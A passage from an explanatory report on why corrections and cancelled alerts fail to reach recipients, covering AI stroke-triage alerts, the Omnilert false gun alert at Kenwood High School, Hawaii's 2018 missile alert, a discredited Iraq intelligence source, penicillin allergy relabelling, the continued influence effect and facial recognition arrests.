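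A correction can go to the person now responsible for the patient, who can change the treatment, and to anyone who acted on the earlier version, who may know what the error has already caused, such as a drug the patient received or advice to the family. Sending it to both risks the confusion seen in Houston, so the message should state which of them has to act. It should also state what has changed, because a doctor who receives the whole report again, with one altered line and perhaps a status code for "corrected", may take it for a duplicate.

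A correction has to be sent as a new alert. In the VA's software, an alert left the inbox once a doctor opened it, so an update would have had nothing to replace. Singh and colleagues suggested retracting unopened alerts that had become unnecessary, for instance because the radiologist had phoned. That would reduce clutter, but it can't help someone who has already read the alert and acted on it.

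### AI alerts that arrive before the radiologist's reading

Some hospitals now send specialists preliminary findings made by software. In a *large vessel occlusion*, a clot blocks one of the brain's main arteries. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, so every step between the scan and treatment matters. Normally a radiologist reads the scan and calls a specialist. The Viz LVO software texts the specialist as soon as it detects a possible blockage, according to BioCentury's *AI software to detect strokes gets FDA clearance*. The FDA's clearance also created a regulatory category that later triage software for medical images could use.

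The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows only a narrow use for software that flags suspected blockages in brain arteries. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) explains that these products only help doctors decide which scans to look at first. They don't provide a diagnosis and can't rule out a blockage, and some don't examine every artery in the brain. A radiologist must still read every scan, flagged or not.

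Invented figures show why this restriction matters. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients with a possible stroke, and 100 have a blocked large vessel. The software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so half of its 180 alerts are correct. An alert is therefore enough reason to wake a specialist to look at the images, but not enough to start an operation. The 820 patients without an alert include 10 with a blockage, so a doctor who treated the lack of an alert as an all-clear would miss a blockage in one of every 82 of these patients.

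FDA wrote to health care providers because information from real-world use suggested that they might not know about these limits. It warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. In July 2023 it added a reference to a newly published study of how the software performs in practice. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices* reports that this FDA-funded study also suggested that providers might be unaware of the intended use. The letter gives no figure for how common the misunderstanding is and describes no specific case of harm.

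In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, Vivek Bansal suggests that if stroke teams rely too much on the alert, it may be because they are trying to do the right thing for the patient under severe time pressure. A faster alert also means the team may work from it for longer before the radiologist's reading arrives.

The alert also means that a radiologist's negative reading has to reach the specialist as a correction, because the specialist may already be preparing to operate. Without the software, nobody would need to call the specialist about a negative reading. In its letter, FDA tells doctors to rely on the radiologist's interpretation but doesn't explain how it should reach a specialist who has already seen the alert. A hospital that buys the software has to arrange that itself.

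### What a confirmed message proves

An app could record that the specialist opened the alert at 2:12. That would prove the message arrived, but not that the specialist knew no radiologist had read the scan. A read-back can't supply what the sender left out, and neither can the receiver's summary in I-PASS.

Stricter definitions of closed-loop communication have the same limit. Healthcare Facilities Today's *The Joint Commission Issues Quick Safety Advisory on Reducing Diagnostic Errors* describes a process in which staff send, receive, acknowledge and act on every result. By that standard, the 71 alerts that clinicians in Houston opened and neglected were failures, but a doctor who promptly treats a false potassium reading has still completed all four steps.

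The receiver has to repeat the uncertainty along with the result. A nurse might read back "potassium 6.8, sample may be damaged, new sample on the way", and a stroke specialist "suspected blockage, radiologist hasn't read it yet". In the College's audit, laboratories that scripted their calls got read-backs slightly more often, so adding a line about uncertainty to the script is an easy first step. The audit didn't test whether such a line changes what doctors do.

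## Cancelled alerts that do not reach everyone who was warned

A read-back works between two people on the phone, but a correction to an AI alert often goes out by text to a dozen or more people, any of whom can act on the original alert before noticing the correction. This happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County on October 20, 2025.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside the school after football practice when Omnilert flagged a possible gun. The company's monitoring staff saw the image before the district did. A spokesperson told The Banner that the staff had "verified" the image because it closely resembled a gun being held. They forwarded it within seconds, with a short video and the camera's location.

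Baltimore County Public Schools published a timeline of what followed.

| Time | Event | Status of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to the district | Awaiting the district's review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it | Dismissed |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | Dismissed 11 minutes earlier |
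| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" | Dismissed 17 minutes earlier |

Three people in the district's review, one of them with the police, reached the right verdict within two minutes, and the safety department did not call for officers. Officers were called anyway. According to Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, the principal independently contacted the resource officer after the safety department had ruled the alert out.

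Allen told The Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only the chip bag. The police department said its officers had responded appropriately given the information they had. They had received a report of a person with a weapon. The word "possible" had been dropped from it, and it did not include the cancellation. Officers will usually treat such a report as true until they can check it.

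Spokespersons for the company and the district said the technology had worked as intended. If the aim is to send people doubtful images to judge, that is a fair description of the software and the first review, but it does not cover the 17 minutes after the cancellation.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated after receiving complaints about the system and reported in November 2025. According to The Banner, 15 people had received the notification, 5 in the school system and 10 in the police department. A member of the police department had also helped cancel the alert, but neither that person's involvement nor the notifications helped the precinct when it received the call.

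The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could miss the text saying the alert was cancelled. The principal reported noticing that text only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds.

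The Banner's summary of the findings does not give the order of those steps. The principal may have tried to check the alert with safety staff and got no answer before calling the resource officer, or may have called the officer without checking and tried to reach safety staff afterwards.

It is also unclear how well anyone knew the rule. The district's spokesperson first told The Banner that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but later clarified that administrators should work directly with central security staff. A principal looking at a picture of an apparent gun could make the same mistake as the spokesperson, who had more time to check.

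District officials told investigators that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The inspector general could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. Investigators also found that the district had held only a few meetings on the alerts and given no individual training. It is therefore unclear whether the principal made the mistake despite being trained or was never trained.

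Principals would also have had little practice. If there were 5,000 alerts spread evenly over the district's 165 schools, each school would have had about 30 in two years. Fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police, so most principals would never have dealt with a real one.

The inspector general recommended that the district:

- review how many people receive alerts
- have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format
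- train executive staff and the police on the procedure twice a year.

The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that the findings affirmed its own review. It had already retrained all administrators and its police partners in November, and had reminded resource officers of the procedure after school hours. These steps help people know the procedure, but a shorter list of recipients would also protect against someone who knows it and forgets it under stress. The district's reply, as The Banner reported it, did not mention shortening the list.

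The inspector general also concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. That describes what the software is designed to detect, but it doesn't show that the error rate is the same for dark-skinned and light-skinned students, which would take a count of false alerts for each group. Allen is Black, and a finding about the software can't answer his grandfather's question of whether the principal would have reported white students.

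### What set off the detector

Omnilert and the inspector general explain the false detection differently. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. The inspector general wrote that the system reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near the hip or pocket, and had not detected a chip bag as a threat.

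The two explanations overlap, since both include how Allen held the object. According to the Newsweek article *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the inspector general also cited the object's reflective properties, which makes the explanations more similar. Police showed Allen the image, and he disagrees with the company about it, saying it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge it.

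Baltimore County had warned people not to bring weapon-like objects to school. That warning could help if the detector reacts to shiny, oddly shaped things, but not if it reacts to how a student holds a phone or a snack. Reviewers would also need to know which of these the detector reacts to, because someone who enlarges the object may be looking at the wrong part of the picture.

### The students' lawsuit

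On November 17, 2026, Allen and the three friends who were with him sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. The claims include unreasonable search, negligence and false imprisonment. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, summarises the students' account of the search. At least six police cars arrived, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the students. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. After finding no weapon, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." If that is accurate, at least one officer knew that the report had started with the software. According to the complaint, the officers had still not seen the cancellation.

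In *Omnilert*, a summary of the case by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students' lawyers say the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that it was still active, and the officer forwarded it to the county police. A screenshot preserves the evidence, but the status it shows does not update. The case also weakens the idea that sending the image protects against error, because the detector and the company's staff had already misread the picture and the next person could easily misread it too.

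In *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the lawyers allege that the system reported a 90% probability of a gun to the school. The inspector general's figures make that number hard to take literally. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of every 10,000 flags, about 400 would reach the district, and fewer than 4 would require police. If a score of 90% meant a 90% chance of a gun that required police, at most about 1 in 90 of the alerts the district received could have had that score.

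In the same figures, even the alerts that passed the company's human review rarely needed police, so its word "verified" meant little. Reviewers sensibly forward every image they can't rule out, because people could die if they miss a gun. But "verified" suggests that they have established what the object is. Someone who saw a 90% score and knew that a person had verified the image would seem to have two reasons to believe there was a gun, but both are weak.

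The lawyers go too far in the other direction when they allege that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". In their press release, the lawyers make the narrower claim that the protocols were insufficient to stop cancelled alerts. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the district had a procedure for dismissing a false alert and staff followed it. The procedure was weak on what everyone else who had received the alert should do.

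The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert says its system worked as designed. The district and the police have defended the first review but acknowledged problems with how people handled the cancellation.

### Why the cancellation did not stop the response

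The district sends most of its copies "for awareness purposes", meaning that recipients don't have to act, but they still can. A principal can call a police officer, and so can ten people in a police department. Each copy sent before the review is finished therefore adds one more person who has a reason to start a response and is able to do so.

The more people receive an alert, the more likely it is that someone will miss its cancellation. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 people besides the reviewers receive an alert, and each has a 10% chance of missing the cancellation, independently of the others. There is then a 72% chance that at least one of them misses it. If each person's chance is only 2%, the chance is still about 22%. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, but a single phone call based on the cancelled alert can do harm.

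Such calls seem to be rare. Kenwood is the one widely reported case in Baltimore County among thousands of alerts, although a needless call that ended quietly might never have made the news. But if there were 5,000 alerts, fewer than 50 needed police at all, so even one armed response to a cancelled alert is a noticeable share of the armed responses the system can be expected to produce.

Sending the cancellation as a separate message made it easy to miss. The principal was examining the image closely, as a careful recipient should, but doing so could hide the cancellation text. Someone who glanced at the alert and put the phone away might have seen the cancellation arrive. Staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it, so speed was not the problem. The students allege that the principal never acknowledged the cancellation. If the system records acknowledgements,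 a missing one could have prompted somebody to call.

The principal then reported the alert outside the system that recorded the verdict. Cancelling an alert in Omnilert blocks the official route, in which the safety department notifies the police, but it doesn't stop a principal from calling an officer or that officer from calling a precinct. The safety staff who had dismissed the alert weren't automatically told about those calls, so they didn't know that anyone needed a second correction. Police were on their way for up to six minutes, and a call from the safety office in that time might have stopped them.

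The time of day may have mattered too. The district said the resource officer called the precinct because the alert came after school hours. During the day, an officer in the building could have walked outside and looked, but that evening everyone who might have asked whether the alert was still active was further from both the student and the people who had reviewed the image.

The lawyers propose logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. These measures would probably have helped, but only if the dispatcher knew the call was about an Omnilert alert. The first officer was responding to a "suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like something a passer-by saw. A dispatcher has no reason to check the status of an alert the caller hasn't mentioned.

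### Keeping the principal out of it

Charles County, Maryland, also installed Omnilert in 2023, but it sends alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, its head of school security, told The Banner that principals are not security experts and that limiting who sees alerts can prevent miscommunication. Principals still contribute local knowledge, but only after trained staff have reviewed the alert, when the team can send the principal a picture and ask who the student is.

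Stoddard said the district had had no false positives, but that depends on what he counts as one, since he also described contacting the parents of flagged students who were playing with toy weapons. Baltimore County's spokesperson said its schools serve far more students, so a central team there has more alerts to handle. The comparison shows that a district can run the system without awareness copies, but it doesn't show that doing so is safer.

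Sending principals a copy of the alert before it is reviewed can help if the gun is real. They can lock the doors or move students away from the entrance at once, when a two-minute wait could be dangerous. A principal can also catch a wrong dismissal, and a rule against calling the police after a cancellation would stop them from reporting a gun that they recognised and the reviewers had missed. But the principal at Kenwood, by their own account, had not noticed the cancellation, so the call did not reflect any disagreement with the reviewers.

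### Hawaii's missile alert

People make the same kind of mistake without AI. On January 13, 2018, at 8:07 a.m., Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting and phone networks, investigated and published its report that April.

A supervisor started an unannounced drill at a shift change by playing a recorded message to the incoming staff. The message was identified as a drill only at its beginning and end, by the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", and the script in between included the sentence "This is not a drill." One employee heard that sentence, reportedly missed the word "exercise", and sent a real alert.

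The governor knew by 8:09 that the alarm was false. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped it from going to more phones but sent nothing to the phones that already had it. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. The governor posted one at 8:24, and later admitted he had not known his Twitter password. A correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning. The agency had no message ready for a false alarm, so staff had to write one and ask federal officials about sending it.

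| | Kenwood, 2025 | Hawaii, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in charge knew that the alarm was false | Within 2 minutes | Within 2 minutes |
| Recipients got a correction the way they got the alarm | Within about 2 minutes | After 38 minutes |
| Why people kept believing the alarm | The principal overlooked the correction | Most people had no correction to read |

In both cases, staff cancelled the alert in the system, which only affected what the system would do next. In Hawaii this prevented further copies, and in Baltimore County it prevented the official call to the police. Neither cancellation changed what people believed from the copies they had already received.

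After the false alert, Hawaii's agency wrote a correction message to keep ready and began requiring two people to send an alert. A ready-made message would have prevented most of the 38-minute delay. It would have made no difference at Kenwood, where the correction had been on the principal's phone for 11 minutes and the resource officer would have learned of it by asking whether anyone had cancelled the alert.

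## Rejected information that stays in the record

Safety staff had cancelled the Kenwood alert only 11 minutes before the principal reported it. A rejected report can also sit in a file for months, until someone who never saw the rejection uses it again. This has three main causes, each needing a different repair: nobody links the correction to the original, copies survive where the correction doesn't reach, or people keep believing what they heard first.

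### The fabrication notice of May 2002

In February 2002, US defence intelligence officers questioned an Iraqi defector. Representatives of the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, had brought him to the attention of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile biological weapons laboratories to evade inspectors. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), traces what happened to his story.

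The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he had made it up. On their advice, Defense HUMINT, the part of DIA that handled human sources, issued a *fabrication notice* in May 2002, warning that the source was unreliable. But it did not recall his report, and nobody attached the notice to the report electronically, so the report stayed in analysts' databases with no sign that anyone doubted it. An analyst who found it had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from that source, which was not always obvious from the text.

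Analysts began using the report again in July 2002. It contributed to that October's National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. President Bush cited the claim in his January 2003 State of the Union address, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war*. On February 5, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that a defector, an Iraqi major, had "confirmed" the mobile laboratories. Nobody had told Powell about the notice, issued nine months earlier.

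Vindy Archives' *Source wasn't trusted* reports that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later said the relevant analysts had "missed a notice". The commission put more of the blame on Defense HUMINT than on the analysts, because Defense HUMINT had no procedure for reissuing a discredited source's earlier reports with a warning or a recall. The commission thought that reissuing the reports this way would probably have caught the error before Powell's speech.

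The first DIA report on the defector also noted that he had passed a lie-detector test, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The report therefore gave its readers a reason to believe him, but the reason not to was in a separate message.

A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the evidence for Powell's speech, but said afterwards that he had not known the claim came from this source. The commission concluded that Defense HUMINT had not prepared properly, because it had not reviewed the information Powell was considering. The division chief had also cleared the report for declassification without noticing that it was the discredited one.

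This defector was not "Curveball", the Iraqi engineer whose invented account was the main basis for the claim about mobile laboratories.

| | The defector | Curveball |
|---|---|---|
| How his account reached DIA | Exiles introduced him | A foreign service questioned him and passed on the results |
| Reports on mobile facilities | 1 | About 100 |
| Formally judged a fabricator | May 2002 | May 2004 |
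| Reports recalled | No | May 2004 |

No US agency had yet formally rejected Curveball's account when analysts relied on it, but the agencies had already correctly rejected the defector's information and then lost track of that verdict. The commission considered this second failure even harder to defend, although it did less damage. The CIA's post-war investigations found that the exile group's sources had a negligible effect on the overall assessments, so the estimate's conclusion would probably have been the same without the defector.

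Another asylum seeker's report also stayed in the record too long. He had reported in 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for biological weapons. He contradicted his own statements in October 2003, but DIA had neither recalled nor corrected the original report by the time of the commission's report.

Defense HUMINT has since begun to reissue a fabricator's reports with the notice or recall attached, and the CIA's director started work on linking reports to their corrections across all the agencies. The commission found that no system recorded which finished papers and briefings had relied on which sources, so even with these changes, agencies could mark a recalled report but couldn't find the conclusions people had drawn from it. A school district could have the same trouble with a dismissed gun alert, because marking the alert "dismissed" doesn't change a monthly count of weapon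 alerts or a note in a student's file.

### Penicillin allergies that return

Researchers have measured this kind of failure more carefully in medicine. About 10% of people in the US have a penicillin allergy in their records, but up to 90% of them are not allergic (Foong, Doron and Wurcel, 2025, *Penicillin allergy delabeling in long-term care facilities*). The label leads doctors to prescribe other antibiotics, which can cost more and carry greater risks. Hospitals test patients, often with a skin test followed by a dose of a penicillin, and remove the label if they don't react. Sometimes a careful interview about the original reaction is enough to remove it.

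A penicillin allergy label often returns to a patient's record after a negative skin test. *Risk of Redocumenting Penicillin Allergy in a Cohort of Patients* (Rimawi, Shah and Cook, 2013) reports on 150 patients with negative skin tests in a system of ten North Carolina hospitals. Within a year, 55 of them returned to one of the hospitals, and 20 of the 55 had the allergy on their record again for no apparent reason.

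Two larger groups had lower rates. *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled* (Monday, Goteti and colleagues, 2022) followed 81 patients, and *A Retrospective Study of Risk Factors for Redocumentation of Penicillin Allergy* (Horbal, Modi and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 445. The review *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* describes a 2026 study with complete follow-up for 88 patients.

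| Study | Cleared patients examined | Labelled allergic again | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimawi and colleagues | 55 | 20 (36%) | Up to 1 year |
| Monday and colleagues | 81 | 19 (23%) | 8 to 16 months |
| Horbal and colleagues | 445 | 81 (18%) | Varied; tests from 2013 to 2019 |
| 2026 study | 88 | 15 (17%) | 1 year |

The 36% covers only patients who came back to hospital, where staff had a chance to re-enter the allergy, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures. Those 20 patients are 13% of all 150, but nobody checked the records of the other 95. About one in five seems a fair summary. MDedge cites a study of 639 patients with negative tests in which a much higher share, 51%, still had the label more than four years later. That figure may include many labels that nobody ever removed.

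In the study by Monday and colleagues, only one of the 19 patients whose allergy was re-entered had had a new reaction. In 18 of the 19 cases, the new entry did not acknowledge that an earlier assessment had cleared the patient. Nurses and medical assistants made 90% of the entries, half of them within about three months of the clearance. Staff then repeated the allergy in a median of 17 notes per patient, so anyone correcting the record again had many more places to check.

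The label also seems to have affected treatment. In North Carolina, 22 of the 35 patients without a renewed label received penicillin or a related antibiotic, compared with none of the 20 relabelled patients. None of the 22 had a bad reaction.

### An empty field looks like an unanswered question

Some rejected labels are never removed in the first place. *Reconciliation of health records following penicillin allergy testing of hospitalized patients* describes 146 hospital patients, 144 of whom tested negative. Staff wrote orders to update the allergy status in 145 of the 146 charts, yet 32 of the patients with negative tests, or 22%, were still listed as allergic in the electronic record. As with the fabrication notice, the original entry stayed unchanged even though the verdict existed elsewhere.

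Deleting the entry creates a different problem. Rimawi and colleagues point out that electronic records don't usually have a way to note that an allergy does *not* exist. After someone deletes "penicillin", the record looks the same as if nobody had asked the patient about allergies. A nurse who then hears "I'm allergic to penicillin" would have good reason to add it again.

The North Carolina team had added a short note about the test to the allergy section, but the label still came back. They later began to list the negative test as an "other allergy", which is clumsy but puts the correction where staff look and might otherwise repeat the mistake. *Penicillin Allergy Assessment and Skin Testing in the Outpatient Setting* similarly recommends a placeholder in the allergy section with the date and result of the test. Staff may miss a result recorded elsewhere. *Using the Electronic Health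 Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* explains that laboratory results and written notes often don't connect to the allergy list.

A school shouldn't simply delete a dismissed gun alert. If a camera flags the same student's umbrella every rainy morning, the next reviewer needs to find "dismissed: umbrella" in the alert history.

### Copies outside the corrected system

Hospitals can correct only their own records. Of the North Carolina patients who came back, 21 lived in care homes, and all 21 care-home records still listed the allergy. The hospitals had not tried to tell the homes or the patients' regular doctors about the test. When a resident returned to hospital, the paperwork could include the old allergy list.

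Of the 20 relabelled patients, 15 lived in care homes, but old paperwork may not be the only reason. Half of the relabelled patients had dementia, compared with 1 of the other 35, and a confused patient can't tell a nurse that the list is wrong. The study had only 55 patients, too few to separate these explanations.

Hospitals usually rely on the discharge summary to inform other doctors. In the study of 146 patients, only 15% of the summaries told the family doctor about the test result, and another 20% were missing.

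A result included in the discharge letter may still not reach the family doctor. The pilot study *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital* reports replies from 13 family doctors eight months after their patients were cleared of the allergy. Three said the letter mentioned the result, five said it didn't, and five said they had received no letter. The researchers could confirm a missing entry in only one hospital record, so most of the doctors who reported no mention had probably not received or read the letter. Ten of the 13 doctors had "no penicillin allergy" on file, but nine of those 10 had never known about the allergy, so their records had not needed correcting.

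Shared databases can preserve the old label too. Three months after one clinic cleared 53 patients, 26% were still listed as allergic to penicillin in the local health information exchange, according to ContagionLive's *35% of Evaluated Patients De-Labeled in Penicillin Allergy Study* (2025). The exchange lets hospitals and practices see each other's records. Pharmacies also keep their own lists. Rimawi and colleagues name these as another place where the label can survive, but they did not check any.

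A correction has to reach every copy of a record, so each additional copy is another chance for the error to survive and return. Suppose a patient is cleared of an allergy that is also on file at a family doctor, a pharmacy and a health information exchange, and each keeps the allergy label 26% of the time, independently of the others. About 59% of such patients would then have at least one wrong record. Staff who trust that record can copy the allergy back into the hospital's own system, where it looks like new information.

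A screenshot of a gun alert and an entry that a police force types into its own log are both copies of this kind. To correct these copies, somebody has to know that they exist, which requires a list of who received the alert and, ideally, where they sent it.

### Copies in people's heads

A single shared record doesn't solve the problem either. The hospitals in the 2026 study had an integrated electronic system, and staff still wrongly relabelled 17% of the patients. One reason is that patients may keep telling staff about an allergy that has been on their records for decades.

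The share of cleared patients who still report the allergy varies widely. In *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label*, 23 of 351 cleared patients (6.6%) still called themselves allergic six months later. Eighteen of them had a reason, since they had reported some kind of adverse event during or after the original study, but the other five did not.

Patients understood much less in the first phase of *Standardized testing and written communication improve patient understanding of beta-lactam allergy testing*. Eight weeks after their tests, only 54% of 65 patients agreed with the clinicians about whether they were allergic. Of the 49 cleared patients, 17 thought they were still allergic or weren't sure. Of the 16 patients with a confirmed allergy, 13 thought they didn't have one or weren't sure, which is a more dangerous mistake.

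The clinics then standardised their tests and gave patients the results in writing. In the second phase, 92% of 95 patients agreed with the clinicians. The improvement is too large to dismiss as chance, but these were different patients and the clinics made both changes at once, so the study can't show how much the written result contributed.

UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tried to deal with records, copies and memory together. According to The Hospitalist, staff documented each negative test and told the patient's regular doctor, and a pharmacist explained the result to the patient. The hospital later added three measures:

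- a second conversation with a pharmacist after the patient went home
- a wallet card with the test result, to show to doctors who use other record systems
- an on-screen warning when someone tries to re-enter the allergy, which also tells the pharmacists, who then call the patient's doctor to ask why.

Staff relabelled 31 of 225 patients (14%). The hospital's team compared this with earlier rates of a third to a half, but it is only slightly below the 17% and 18% in the more recent studies. Some patients had been followed for just 90 days, and there was no control group. One of the 15 patients who received every measure was relabelled, compared with 14 of the 98 who had only the first conversation and the entry in the record, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

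The on-screen warning has a clear advantage over a system that refuses the entry, because staff can still restore a justified label. Horbal and colleagues excluded 11 of their 456 patients because staff had restored the allergy label after a documented reaction to penicillin. A block would have kept those labels out of the record. A dismissed gun alert calls for the same caution. A student who was holding a phone in October could bring a gun in March, so the next reviewer should see the old dismissal, but it should not suppress a new alert.

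### The continued influence effect

Patients have personal reasons to hold on to an old belief, such as fear of a reaction, but psychologists find a weaker form of this persistence in people with nothing at stake. They call it the *continued influence effect*: false information tends to keep affecting people's reasoning after someone has corrected it.

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, for example carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws it. The researchers then ask questions that don't refer directly to the cause, such as what could have led to the explosions. Many participants still mention the liquids, including some who remember the correction.

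*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that participants who read a correction rely on the false cause less than those who don't, but often more than people who never heard of that cause. An organisation therefore can't assume that a cancellation has worked just because everyone pressed "read". A principal could truthfully confirm having seen the cancellation and still regard the student as a threat.

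On average, misinformation has very little effect on people's beliefs after it has been corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05 between corrected misinformation and people's later beliefs, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

However, averages like this one need caution. Simmons (2025) argues in *Meaningless Means #4* that they mix good studies with badly designed ones. Researchers also disagree about how well corrections work. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their analysis of corrections on scientific topics against critics who conclude, more optimistically, that such corrections are effective.

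According to Walter and Tukachinsky, corrections work less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late. A gun alert from an official system, copied to 15 people, can easily meet the first two of these conditions. Corrections work better when they come from the source of the error, which is a reason to send a cancellation through the same system as the alert.

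### Why "cancelled" is a weak correction

The wording of a correction matters too. In one experiment in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, about 170 people read an account with a false detail about a minivan and later answered six open questions. Those who had received an alternative to the false detail mentioned the minivan 0.72 times on average, compared with 1.29 times among those who had not. A correction that directly addressed the minivan reduced mentions even more than the alternative did.

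A common explanation is that people remember an event as a connected story. If they are told only that the liquids did not cause the fire, the story is missing a cause, so the old one comes to mind when someone asks about the explosions. Telling them it was arson gives them a new cause that fits the story. Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that coherent corrections work better is consistent with this account.

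A recipient of a gun alert is in a similar position. The picture shows a dark object in a student's hand, and "alert cancelled" doesn't explain what it is. The recipient may not even know whether a reviewer rejected the detection or somebody merely closed the case. "Not a gun" corrects the claim, and "Not a gun. It's a phone, as the next frame shows" also gives the recipient another explanation for the object. These experiments used written stories, so we are extrapolating if we expect the same benefit for a frightened principal looking at a photograph.

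Reviewers can't always provide that explanation. A reviewer may be sure that an object is too thin to be a gun without knowing what it is, and a guess could add a second error to the record. The reviewer can still write "Not a gun: too thin, object unknown," which corrects the alert directly and gives the next reader a reason to believe the correction.

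## How an unconfirmed alert comes to be treated as fact

A clearly worded correction can still fail if the last person in the chain treats the alert as certain. For example, many police departments tell officers that a facial recognition match is only a lead, but officers have still arrested people with little other evidence.

A facial recognition search starts with a *probe image*, such as a frame from a security camera. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), a court filing by the American Civil Liberties Union and others, the software compares the face with the photos in a database and typically lists the closest ones, each with a score. If the culprit has no photo in the database, every name on the list is wrong, however high the scores. Suppose the culprit is in the database in half of searches, and the software ranks him first in 80% of those. The top name is then right in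 only 40% of searches.

### What officers do with a match

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 US police departments that used facial recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests, and 23 of those departments gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One officer's report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

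These figures count departments, not arrests, so a department that did this once counts the same as one that does it every week. The other 52 departments may be better or worse. Nobody knows how many of the arrests were wrongful either. The Washington Post found at least eight, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists further cases up to August 2025. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) reports that many people arrested after a match never learn that there was one, so other wrongful arrests may never be discovered.

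Police credit facial recognition software with helping to solve difficult cases, and it is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos. But officers often have blurred images and choose one face from a list, and researchers had not independently tested the software's accuracy under those conditions.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The security video was badly lit, a hat hid part of his face, and he never looked straight at the camera. A state image examiner picked Robert Williams's photo from the hundreds that facial recognition software had returned. It came from an expired driving licence, and according to Williams's complaint, the search had not matched his current one.

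According to the complaint, the detective followed up this lead by putting Williams's current licence photo in a set of six and arranging for a security consultant who worked for the shop to view them. She chose Williams, although she had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the same video. Police had already told her that they had a facial recognition lead.

The detective then requested an arrest warrant. He mentioned the match but allegedly left out the facts that made it unreliable, including that the consultant had never seen the thief in person. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and jailed him for about 30 hours. According to the complaint, he was on his way home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft. The city later paid him $300,000 in a settlement, without admitting liability.

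### Angela Lipps in Fargo

In 2025, detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from a bank. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photo from a fake ID through their own facial recognition system and found what their chief described as a "potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Lipps lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to Fargo.

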